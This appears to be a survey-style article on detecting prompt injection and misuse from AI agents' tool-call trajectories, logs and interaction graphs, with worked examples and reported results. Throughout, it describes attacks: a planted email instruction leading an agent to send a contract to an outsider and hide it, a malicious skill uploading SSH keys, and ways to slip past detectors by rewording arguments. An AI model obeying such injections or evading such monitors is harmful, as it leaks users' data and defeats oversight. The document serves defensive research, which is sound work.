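# Detecting prompt injection and misuse from AI agents' action sequences and interaction graphs

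## What an agent's actions reveal, and what a detector must decide

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email search or a payment function, and reading what they return. It also keeps state between turns, makes multi-step plans and changes its environment (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). Each run can leave a record of the tools the agent called, the arguments it passed and what they returned. Security researchers use this record to find runs that served the wrong purpose, either because an attacker planted an instruction in something the agent read or because its user wanted something harmful.

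An agent's final answer is a poor place to look for prompt injection or misuse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final response. They succeeded against all 13 models in the competition, which dated from 2025. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, value logs because they record intermediate decisions and tool interactions that the final output often omits. Most agent products expose a history of tool calls, but these logs are, according to Dziemian and colleagues, too long and complex for people to check by hand, so software has to check them.

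### The agent loop, and how an attacker enters it

*ReAct* (2022) popularised the now-standard loop. It widened the agent's choices from A, the actions that an environment offers, to A ∪ L, where L is anything the model can write in ordinary language, so the agent can reason in words between actions. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, represents one turn of the loop as (r, a, x, o). The model produces a thought r, picks a tool a, fills in the arguments x and receives the tool's output as an observation o. The loop then repeats, with o added to the text that the model reads. One such turn is a step, and the ordered record of a whole run is a trajectory.

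Take an invented example. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the latest message from a supplier. Normally the assistant makes three calls:

`search_inbox` → `read_email` → `summarise`

Now suppose the supplier's message contains an extra paragraph, addressed to any automated assistant that opens it, with an instruction to send the current contract to an address outside the company. If the assistant complies, the trajectory becomes:

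`search_inbox` → `read_email` → `search_files` → `send_email` → `summarise`

The user still gets her summary, and nothing in it need mention the contract.

This is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker only had to control what one tool returned, and did not touch the user's request, the model or the tools themselves. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The developer's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model in one input, so the model has to work out which parts to obey.

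In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction into the agent's input, for example to override the developer's rules for a customer-service agent. The attack text is therefore in the request rather than in an observation. When the attacker is also the agent's user, direct injection overlaps with misuse.

Misuse can happen without anyone tricking the agent. An employee who asks the email assistant to send the contract to a competitor is misusing it, even though an assistant that complies does exactly what its user wanted. A hijacked run contains a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's actions, which a detector can search for. A misused agent may produce no such mismatch, so the detector has to judge the request or its consequences instead. Research has mostly studied the two problems separately. Of the eight earlier agent benchmarks that Dziemian and colleagues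 compare, six test indirect injection, while AgentHarm tests direct misuse. Chu's survey leaves out human misuse, treating it as the subject of a separate literature.

### Why look at actions

A defender can also look beyond the assistant's actions, for example by using an input filter, a classifier that checks incoming text for planted instructions. The filter might stop the supplier's message before the assistant acts on it. But because it examines only the message, it cannot establish whether the assistant obeyed.

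Other methods examine the model's internals. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe earlier work that compares a model's activations before and after it reads a block of text, and treats a large shift as a sign that the model has drifted from its task. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) discusses MindGuard, which uses the model's attention weights to build a graph of what each decision depended on. MindGuard reaches 94–99% average precision at detecting tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. A company that rents its model through an ordinary API can't use either method because it has no access to the model's internals.

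A detector based on actions needs only the record of the run, and sometimes only part of it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a monitor that receives tool names and arguments but no observations, so it never reads the injected text. If a detector runs only on finished trajectories, the agent has already sent the contract by the time the detector receives the `send_email` call. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that runs alongside the agent and halts it after a bad step and before the next. This would stop the agent from sending the contract if the alarm came at `search_files`, but an alarm at `send_email` would come one step too late.

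### The descent from intrusion detection

Researchers were detecting attacks from software's behaviour long before AI agents existed. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls of sendmail, a Unix mail program. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. They slid a short window along traces of normal runs and stored which calls followed which, and at what distance. For a new trace, they counted the pairs missing from that store. Normal behaviour was compact, with 112 test messages producing over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 stored patterns. Most of the attacks they tried pushed the mismatch rate to between one and five percent. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) then trained classifiers on normal and intrusion traces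 together, while Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, gathered normal behaviour from live use as well as from staged runs. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs have static code, with system calls at fixed places in it. An AI agent's model instead chooses each call as it runs, so a new request can produce a new but legitimate order of calls.

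A plain sequence also doesn't show which event influenced which. Provenance graphs record this, with processes, files and network connections as nodes and the causal links between them as edges. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field, Inam, Chen and colleagues credit the BackTracker system with the first demonstration that such a graph can help investigate an intrusion. An analyst can trace backwards from a suspicious event to its root cause, or forwards to everything the attack affected. In the email example, the backward trace would run from the outgoing message to the file search and then to the supplier's email. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) sort current systems by whether they flag a whole graph, single nodes or a connected subgraph. Reported accuracy in this field is near perfect, but adoption has lagged, and Zheng and colleagues point to the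 effort analysts still need to interpret the flagged activity.

### Five decisions

Papers on agent security use the word "detector" for systems that do quite different jobs. A detector may have to decide any of the following:

1. Is this trajectory unusual for this agent?
2. Was an injection present in what the agent read?
3. Did the agent obey it?
4. At which step did the injection enter, and which later steps served it?
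5. Where several agents work together, which one is compromised?

In the hijacked email run, the injection enters through the observation at `read_email`, and the agent obeys it at `search_files` and `send_email`. AgentDrift labels every step in this way. The run is also unusual if the assistant rarely sends files. Because the run has only one agent, a detector doesn't have to work out which agent is compromised. To detect misuse, it must also decide whether the user's own request was harmful.

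A few more invented runs of the same assistant show why these are separate decisions rather than one decision at different levels of detail.

| Invented run | Tools called | Injection present | Injection obeyed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | `search_inbox`, `read_email`, `summarise` | No | No | No |
| Assistant reads the planted instruction and ignores it | `search_inbox`, `read_email`, `summarise` | Yes | No | No |
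| Assistant sends the contract to the attacker | `search_inbox`, `read_email`, `search_files`, `send_email`, `summarise` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User wants a summary, and wants the company's lawyer to have the contract | `search_inbox`, `read_email`, `search_files`, `send_email`, `summarise` | No | No | No |
| User wants a summary, and wants a competitor to have the contract | `search_inbox`, `read_email`, `search_files`, `send_email`, `summarise` | No | No | Yes |

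These five situations produce only two sequences of tool names. A detector that receives only the names cannot tell the ordinary summary from the resisted injection, or the lawyer from the attacker. These cases differ in the user's request, the recipient's address and the text of the email.

### Unusual does not mean malicious

The run with the lawyer is a hard negative, a harmless trajectory that looks like an attack. Agents also produce strange trajectories by working badly. *TrajAD* targets anomalies such as invented tool parameters, infinite loops and redundant actions, none of which requires an attacker.

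Early intrusion detection had the same difficulty. Forrest and colleagues tested a harmless fault in which two mailboxes endlessly forward messages to each other. With their longest window, 2.3% of the possible patterns in that trace were mismatches, compared with 0.3% for a successful attack through sendmail's "decode" address. These figures come from single typical traces, but no threshold on that percentage would catch this attack without also flagging the mail loop. Thirty years later, Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem in the published reports of OCR-APT, a system that has a language model explain suspicious provenance subgraphs. The reports described `vmstat` and `lsof`, routine commands for checking memory use and open files, as reconnaissance by an intruder. Zheng and colleagues blame the lack of any baseline for normal activity on those machines.

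An attack can also look ordinary. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately designed scenarios in which the harmful action fits the agent's current job. In one, an assistant checking for urgent mail marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Such an assistant routinely marks mail as read, and the harm comes entirely from the choice of message. Chu argues more broadly that a combination of actions can cause harm even when the agent had permission to take each one.

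### An attempted attack is not a successful one

Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successes in the competition's 271,588 attempts, or about 3.2%, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew the exact tool call they had to produce, which is more than most real attackers would know. These success rates do not transfer easily to other attacks. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically against a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%.

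A busy agent's log may therefore contain many injections that the agent read but did not follow. For an operator who wants to find compromised runs, an alarm on any of these is a false alarm. Pinjari and Saint-Germain take this point from work on a defence called MELON, which found that many injected tasks fail to redirect the model, so flagging them would interrupt harmless work unnecessarily. Failed attempts are still worth recording separately. When CAISI repeated attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, so an attacker who fails once has good reason to try again. The operator can use a failed attempt to identify a source to distrust, but after a successful one may also need to undo the agent's actions.

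Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. CAISI counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. It ran its tests on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), fixed checks inspect AgentDojo's state after the run, for instance to see whether an email was sent. Pinjari and Saint-Germain use a looser criterion and count a trajectory as compromised as soon as one step serves the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues use a stricter one in 32 of their 41 scenarios, where the agent must take the harmful action and conceal it in its final response. If an agent leaked the contract and then told the user, the attack would count as a failure in those scenarios.

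These definitions can produce very different counts of compromises. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite results from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, in which injections diverted the agent in 17–86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. If the email assistant searches for the contract on the attacker's behalf and then stops, that is a compromise under AgentDrift's rule but not under CAISI's. A detector trained under one rule and tested under the other will be marked wrong in such cases for giving the answer it was trained to give.

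### Counting right and wrong answers

A detector's score also depends on which question it is meant to answer. In an invented example, a detector reads 500 trajectories and flags 150.

| What happened in the run | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed an injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent resisted an injection | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No injection | 20 | 330 | 350 |

If the detector's job is to find agents that obeyed, only the top row contains attacks. Its 90 flagged runs are true positives and the 10 missed ones are false negatives. The other two rows together give 60 false positives (harmless runs that the detector flagged) and 340 true negatives (harmless runs that it let pass). These four counts form the confusion matrix, and the usual measures all follow from it:

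- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 90 / 100 = 0.90.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are attacks: 90 / 150 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 1.08 / 1.50 = 0.72.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that the detector flags: 60 / 400 = 0.15.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall than an ordinary average would be (0.75 here), so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging every run when attacks are scarce in the test set. F1 excludes true negatives, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are attacks.

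The same detector with the same 150 flags scores differently if the question is whether an injection was present. The cases in the middle row then count as attacks, bringing the total to 150. The detector flagged 130 of these and raised 20 false alarms, so precision and recall are both 130 / 150, and F1 rises from 0.72 to 0.87. AgentDrift's software supports both ways of counting, and by default counts only successful compromises as attacks. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which way the researchers counted.

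Many detectors give each run a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a run raises an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank attacks above harmless runs across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, with a tie counting as half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The operator still has to pick a threshold, and recall, precision, F1 and the false-alarm rate all depend on that choice.

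## Recording an agent's actions as a sequence or a graph

A detector can use only the information in the log. Its designer must decide which events to log, which fields to keep, where to record them, how to link them and when to score the result. Each choice limits the later ones. For example, if the log contains only tool names, later analysis cannot determine which email supplied the address to which an agent sent a contract.

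### Events and fields

Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that most logging methods cover individual calls to models and tools well. They cover messages between agents less consistently, because the log must also link the sender's and receiver's entries for the same exchange.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, offers a common format for recording an agent's actions. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation that can point to the larger operation it belongs to. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operation names such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, along with identifiers for the agent and the conversation. OpenTelemetry also has fields for a tool call's ID and arguments. The conventions are still in development, so these names may change.

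In the email example, each extra field separates runs that would otherwise look alike.

| Field | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tool name | Separates the ordinary summary from runs that send a file |
| Arguments | Give the recipient's address |
| Observation | Contains the planted instruction, if there was one |
| User's request | Separates the lawyer, whom the user named, from the attacker |
| Permissions | Could separate the lawyer from the competitor, if company rules say who may receive contracts |
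| Stated reasoning | Gives the agent's own account of why it acted |

Logs usually include inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues found that fewer include reasoning or permissions. Some model providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, so the operator can read only the agent's actions.

The log fields most useful for detection are also the most sensitive. A full log of the email assistant would contain the supplier's message and the contract, so anyone who stole the log could read both without hijacking the assistant. OpenTelemetry makes the messages sent to the model an opt-in field. Keeping only tool names and timings avoids most of this exposure but loses most of the distinctions in the table. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* compares the two kinds of input directly.

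### Inside the agent or outside it

Most logging methods run inside the agent's own software and record each call to a model or tool, so their logs can't break an action into smaller steps. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a malicious skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The skill tells the agent to run `sync_cache.sh` before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys to an outside server, then carries out the check that the user expected. The agent's log contains only one successful command, but the operating system's record shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to the server.

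AgentSpy collects this second kind of record. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. For one type of analysis, it condenses each run into a star graph. A central node represents the run, and edges with counts connect it to each command the agent ran, file it read or wrote, and host it contacted. The graph leaves out the order of events and which process did what, partly because process IDs change from run to run while the names of files and hosts do not.

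To compare two runs, AgentSpy turns the counts for each type of resource into proportions and calculates

similarity = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)

where pₐ and p_b are a resource's shares in runs a and b. Suppose one run makes three quarters of its connections to one host and a quarter to another, while a second run splits them evenly. Their similarity is (0.5 + 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. AgentSpy averages this over commands, files and hosts.

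Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. They then compared sets of three runs of the same task with sets in which one or two runs were replaced by runs of another task. Runs in the unmixed sets were more similar to each other in 92.2% of comparisons, which shows that the graph carries information about what the agent was doing. None of the runs contained an attack, so the result is not a detection rate. The test was also fairly easy, because the other task was always the one whose skill instructions differed most from the original task's.

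The AgentSpy attack test used simple rules instead of the star graph. A single system call can trigger an alert, for example by reading a private key or contacting a host outside an approved list. The test included five runs of one scripted attack from each of five categories, plus another 25 runs in which the skill didn't tell the agent to run the malicious script. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of them. All four misses were in the backdoor category, where the script added a malicious remote address to a Git repository's settings. The agent never sent anything to that address, and the change stayed within the folder where the agent was allowed to write.

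AgentSpy raised no alerts in the other 32 runs, including seven in which the agent had the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. Its rules therefore respond to the agent's actions, not to the presence of an injection. Even if the runs were independent, zero alarms in 32 would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The runs also covered only five tasks.

Recording from outside the agent can also miss actions. If `send_email` runs on a mail provider's server, the local machine's record may contain only an encrypted connection to a host that the assistant contacts all day. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, make this point about remote tools in general. Their system keeps the agent's log and the operating system's record as separate evidence, then joins them in one graph. A command in the agent's log doesn't prove that the matching process ran. The operating system's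 record shows which processes ran, but it may not identify the agent or tool call behind them. Both records are still needed alongside OpenTelemetry traces, which contain spans only for software that someone has instrumented.

It is unclear how much outside recording slows an agent down. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, but with ten runs on each side they could have detected only a large one. Wong and Chen measured median slowdowns of 62% to 409%. Their test programs mostly read files, wrote files and started processes, and the shortest normally took less than a tenth of a second. The tasks in the AgentSpy test took from about 20 seconds to 17 minutes and varied a lot between runs, so a fixed delay would be much harder to notice.

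### The email run in three encodings

Suppose the log has kept each call, its arguments and its result. The simplest encoding is a **token sequence**. Give each tool a number:

`search_inbox` = 1, `read_email` = 2, `search_files` = 3, `send_email` = 4, `summarise` = 5

The ordinary summary becomes 1, 2, 5, while the hijacked run and the run with the lawyer both become 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Tokens can include more than the tool's name. For instance, emails to outside addresses can have their own number, but this doesn't distinguish those two runs if the lawyer works at an outside firm.

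A **session graph** represents each tool call as a node and can link calls that are far apart in the sequence. The version below also has a node for the user's request.

| From | To | Link | Hijacked run | Lawyer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | `search_inbox` | Order | Yes | Yes |
| `search_inbox` | `read_email` | Order, message ID | Yes | Yes |
| `read_email` | `search_files` | Order | Yes | Yes |
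| `search_files` | `send_email` | Order, file ID | Yes | Yes |
| `send_email` | `summarise` | Order | Yes | Yes |
| `read_email` | `summarise` | Text of the message | Yes | Yes |
| `read_email` | `send_email` | Recipient's address | Yes | No |
| User's request | `send_email` | Recipient's address | No | Yes |

Recorded as graphs, the two runs differ in where the recipient's address came from. The graph doesn't help detect misuse, because the address comes from the user whether the user names the lawyer or a competitor.

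An **interaction graph** is useful once there is a second agent. Suppose the email assistant can no longer search files and has to ask a document agent to do it.

| From | To | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| User | Email assistant | Request for a summary |
| Email assistant | `search_inbox` | Tool call |
| Email assistant | `read_email` | Tool call |
| `read_email` | Email assistant | Result containing the planted instruction |
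| Email assistant | Document agent | Message asking for the contract |
| Document agent | `search_files` | Tool call |
| Document agent | Email assistant | Message containing the contract |
| Email assistant | `send_email` | Tool call with the attacker's address |
| Email assistant | `summarise` | Tool call |

The document agent's own trajectory contains a request from a known agent and one file search, as most of its trajectories probably do. The planted instruction appears only in the assistant's part of the graph. SentinelAgent, a monitor for multi-agent systems, uses a similar graph. Each agent and tool appears only once, however often it acts, so the edges need timestamps for the detector to recover the order of events.

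### Links based on influence

An order edge contains only the fact that one event followed another. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, add edges for ways in which one event could have influenced another. They use four rules, all of which rely on fields in the log and need no language model:

1. **Stored state.** If one event writes to a stored item, such as a note, and a later event reads it, an edge joins the write to the read.
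2. **Identifiers.** If a tool returns an identifier, such as a transaction ID, and a later call uses it, an edge joins the result to that call.
3. **Batches.** If the model issues several tool calls in one message, an edge joins each call to the message.
4. **Calls and results.** An edge joins each tool call to its result. This shortens a path only when other events come between them.

They then measure the distance from an injection to a sensitive action, such as sending an email, in two ways. The sequence distance D_T counts steps along the order edges alone. The influence distance D_I is the shortest path when the new edges are included. The gap is G = D_T − D_I, which can't be negative because adding edges never makes the shortest path longer. In one 26-event run, the injection came 16 steps before the assistant sent an email, but the influence graph contained a path of only five steps.

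Hossain and Haldar tested this on 360 long trajectories built with AgentDojo's software, using four models. The trajectories contained 454 pairs of an injection and a sensitive action. The influence distance was shorter in 96.9% of pairs, with a median gap of nine steps. A call and its result are arguably two halves of one event. When the edges between them were removed, the influence distance was still shorter in 91.0% of pairs, but the median gap fell to three steps.

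The result depends heavily on the kind of task. Half of the injection tasks in the long trajectories had the agent save something and retrieve it later, and the first rule links those two steps. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which have no such notes, the influence distance was shorter in only 33.8% of 231 pairs. Those runs were also much shorter, with a median sequence distance of 5 compared with 23, so an edge could shorten the distance by less.

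A short path does not prove that the agent used the injected text. Hossain and Haldar found no significant link between the gap and attack success after controlling for sequence distance, type of attack and model (p = 0.088). This analysis covered the two OpenAI models, the only ones on which these attacks succeeded often enough to analyse. They also replayed the recorded runs through a gate that blocks a sensitive action if untrusted content is within k steps of it. The table shows what the gate blocked using influence distance but would have let through using sequence distance.

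| Threshold k | Extra attacks blocked | Extra harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | 3 |
| 8 | 48 | 15 |
| 10 | 71 | 34 |

There were 201 attack decisions and only 73 harmless ones, so at k = 10 the influence edges alone caused nearly half of the harmless actions to be blocked. The gain at the strictest thresholds added no false alarms but was too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

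### When matching goes wrong

These four rules would not shorten the path in the hijacked email run. The planted instruction arrives in the result of `read_email`, and the call to `send_email` comes three events later. The attacker's address is ordinary text in the message, not an identifier that the tool returned, so no rule links it directly to the outgoing email. To draw that edge, a detector has to match the address in the message to the same address in the `send_email` call.

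*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a gate that stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of what the agent reads and compares them with later calls that could carry the material somewhere it shouldn't go. The method can miss an edge if the agent changes the text. In one test, a planted file falsely claimed that the user had approved the permanent deletion of some emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first call to a simulated deletion tool, but the agent rewrote the parameters and its next call went through. An attacker could try the same thing in the email example by spelling out the address in words for the assistant to convert back.

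Matching can also produce false edges. If the supplier's message and the user's request both contain the lawyer's address, a text match would link the message to `send_email` even though the assistant was following the user. Zhang and colleagues found that AGATE denied at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. They attribute five of the eight denials to legitimate reuse of content and two to files that shared a name. The eighth correctly applied the rule. Four other false matches disappeared once AGATE stopped checking the fields in which the agent describes a command, which don't need checking because the description isn't sent anywhere.

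A graph built from incomplete records can contain wrong links. ExecWeave links a command in the agent's log to a process on the machine by looking for matching processes within a short window, at most three seconds by default. It draws an edge only if it finds exactly one match, and labels the edge as inferred. It correctly drew no edge when Wong and Chen gave it several candidates, but it could link the command to the wrong process when they removed the true one and left a single lookalike.

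ExecWeave's portable version takes snapshots of running processes at intervals, so it can miss any process that starts and finishes between two snapshots. In a test with 30 processes that each lasted about 16 milliseconds, it missed all of them when it took snapshots every 500 milliseconds and caught 18 when it took them every 20 milliseconds. A detector trained on a graph with such gaps should therefore receive the label on each edge, so that it can treat a guessed edge differently from one based on an identifier that the system recorded.

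### Scoring during or after the run

A detector that waits for a finished trajectory has the most evidence, can use later events to interpret earlier ones, and makes one decision per run. A detector that scores a trajectory as it grows has to decide from the steps so far. In the email example, the ordinary and hijacked runs call the same tools until `search_files`, and the recipient's address appears only when the assistant proposes to call `send_email`. The detector can still stop the email if it scores that proposal before the tool runs.

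Scoring at every step also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-step run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A threshold chosen on finished runs may therefore be far too sensitive for live use. Of the 27 methods for structuring agent logs that Wang and colleagues compare, 19 can't be used live because they work only after the records are complete.

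Live scoring can make the agent wait or run in the background, and AGATE combines the two. Before a tool runs, the agent's software sends the proposed call to a gate and waits. The gate checks whether the operator or an authentic approval permits the call, where the call's data came from, and whether it resembles a known dangerous command. It then allows the call, denies it or asks for approval. A separate process writes the events and the reasons for each decision to a graph, so the agent doesn't wait for storage.

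The gate and the background logging also fail differently. In the version tested on DeepSeek Harness, software that runs agents, an error in the gate blocks the call, which is safer but can stop legitimate work. An error in the logging lets the agent continue and may leave the record incomplete. With some agent software, operators can't choose to block calls. For example, the connection to OpenCode that Zhang and colleagues tested could record a suspicious call but not block it.

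Background records also need checking for completeness. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the graph from stored events, and it matched the live graph in all 63 test scenarios on both platforms. This shows that the storage was consistent, but an event that was never logged would be missing from both graphs. Where they had a list of expected events, the logs contained 89% of them on one platform and 87% on the other. They also replayed 5,033 stored events in 0.24 seconds, but did not measure how long the gate delays a live call.

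## Learning normal behaviour from clean trajectories

A detector can learn an agent's normal behaviour from clean trajectories and flag any run that departs from it, as Forrest and colleagues did for the sendmail program. It needs no examples of attacks, so it may catch new kinds of attack. But unusual runs aren't always attacks, so the detector's usefulness depends on the agent and on what its profile of normal behaviour contains.

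### A table of transitions

The simplest profile is a table of how often one tool follows another. Suppose the email assistant's clean runs give these invented probabilities.

| Transition | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| `search_inbox` → `read_email` | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| `read_email` → `summarise` | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| `read_email` → `search_files` | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| `search_files` → `send_email` | 0.05 | 2.996 |
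| `send_email` → `summarise` | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The last column is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is close to zero for a common transition and large for a rare one. A run's score is the average over its n transitions:

score = −(1/n) Σ ln p(next tool | current tool)

The ordinary summary has two transitions and scores (0.105 + 0.511) / 2 = 0.31. The hijacked run has four and scores (0.105 + 3.912 + 2.996 + 4.605) / 4 = 2.90. Any threshold between these values separates them. The run in which the user asked the agent to send the contract to her lawyer also scores 2.90, so the same threshold would raise a false alarm.

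The average can also hide an attack in a long run. If 19 transitions have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.30, slightly lower than for the ordinary summary. Scoring each run by its rarest transition avoids this, but one odd step can then flag a long and otherwise normal run. Transitions missing from the clean runs have an estimated probability of zero, which makes the score infinite. A common fix is to add one to every count. With five tools and 500 recorded transitions out of `read_email`, an unseen transition then has a probability of 1/505 and adds 6.2 to the sum.

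None of these adjustments helps when the attack leaves the order of tools alone. Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to the supplier, and the supplier's message contains an instruction to send the reply to another address. With or without the instruction, the assistant makes the same calls:

`search_inbox` → `read_email` → `send_email`

If `send_email` follows `read_email` with probability 0.3, both runs score 0.65 because the attacker changed only the recipient, which the table doesn't include.

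### Longer histories and limits on arguments

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a firewall that adds both history and arguments to the table. Praetor turns clean runs into an automaton, a map of the moves an agent may make from each state. A state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it. For each move, the map also stores limits on the arguments. A number must fall within the range seen in the clean runs, slightly widened, and a category must match one already seen. For free text, Praetor uses a sentence embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning, and requires it to be close to the average of the earlier examples. Praetor stops any call that breaks a limit from running.

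Dang tested different history lengths against attacks that open with three harmless calls and end in a malicious one. All of the attacks succeeded when a state included only one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none did with three. Three was probably enough partly because the harmless openings were three calls long. Longer histories divided the clean runs among so many states that legitimate moves became too rare to keep, and the share of harmless tasks that failed because of a blocked call rose from 2.0% with three earlier tools to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five.

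On three structured workflows from Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated agents and attacks, Praetor cut the attack success rate from 79.0% to 2.2%. For the customer-service agent, though, the clean runs came from another dataset, ToolBench. In 42% of the attempted multi-step data thefts against that agent, Praetor blocked the attack because the final tool never appeared in the clean runs, so a plain list of permitted tools would have blocked it too.

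Limits on an argument's meaning are weak against an attacker who can choose the words. When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants passed. Praetor can also require an exact match for sensitive arguments such as file paths. This cut the pass rate to 0.4%, assuming the operator had listed every sensitive argument. In the reply task, requiring an exact match on recipients would block the email to the attacker, but it would also block the assistant's first reply to any new supplier.

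### TraceAegis: a hierarchy of tools, and rules for using them

An automaton can reject a harmless run just because the agent did two independent things in a new order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) tries to learn which differences in order matter. It uses the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs, all recorded at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

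One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up a list of symptom keywords, queries a triage tool for suitable departments, and fetches a checklist from each one. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may fetch the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists in either order.

TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels:

1. It gives each tool a provisional level based on its earliest position in any clean trace.
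2. It goes through each trace and moves tools towards the top where necessary, so that levels never go back up along a trace or skip a level on the way down.
3. Whenever a tool moves, it rechecks every trace containing that tool, and it repeats this until nothing changes.

TraceAegis puts the keyword lookup on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and both departments on level 3. It then splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. The patient's trace becomes keywords → triage → orthopaedics and keywords → triage → psychiatry, whichever department came first. A new combination of departments passes as long as each unit has appeared before.

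This flexibility can discard useful evidence. Suppose the email assistant's clean runs contain only summaries and replies. `summarise` and `send_email` would share a level because each follows `read_email`. If an injection makes the assistant send an email in the middle of a summary task, the trace splits into an ordinary reply and summary, and both pass. The transition table would have given `send_email` → `summarise` a very low probability.

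The second part of the profile has to catch such cases. A language model reads each clean unit and writes a rule that states a behaviour and its conditions, for example that a patient with knee pain goes to orthopaedics. It then merges the rules for units with the same sequence of tools. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule accepts either symptom.

To check a new trace, TraceAegis splits it into units and flags the trace if any unit is unfamiliar. Otherwise, the language model extracts each unit's conditions and compares them with the stored rule. Two sets of conditions match if they have at least one similar item, and the model ignores extra items. This tolerates differences in wording but could miss some attacks. For example, if an injection kept the supplier as the first recipient and added the attacker as a second, the supplier's address might be enough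 for a match.

### Results by type of abnormality

Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis-Bench from the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent has 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of tools, either because the user asked for something outside the agent's purpose, such as a search for sensitive files, or because a tool returned a malicious response. The other half keep a familiar sequence but break the logic connecting its steps. For example, the triage tool sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry, or the user tells the purchasing agent to submit a service request through the equipment division.

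The table shows how many abnormal traces each of three models caught, out of 150 of each type, when Liu and colleagues prompted the model directly and when they used it within TraceAegis.

| Detector | Clinic, unfamiliar sequence | Clinic, familiar sequence | Purchasing, unfamiliar sequence | Purchasing, familiar sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 120 | 113 | 143 | 84 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 141 | 148 | 150 | 130 |
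| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 113 | 120 | 134 | 13 |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 142 | 149 | 150 | 130 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT alone | 135 | 93 | 64 | 40 |
| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B-IT | 143 | 137 | 150 | 64 |

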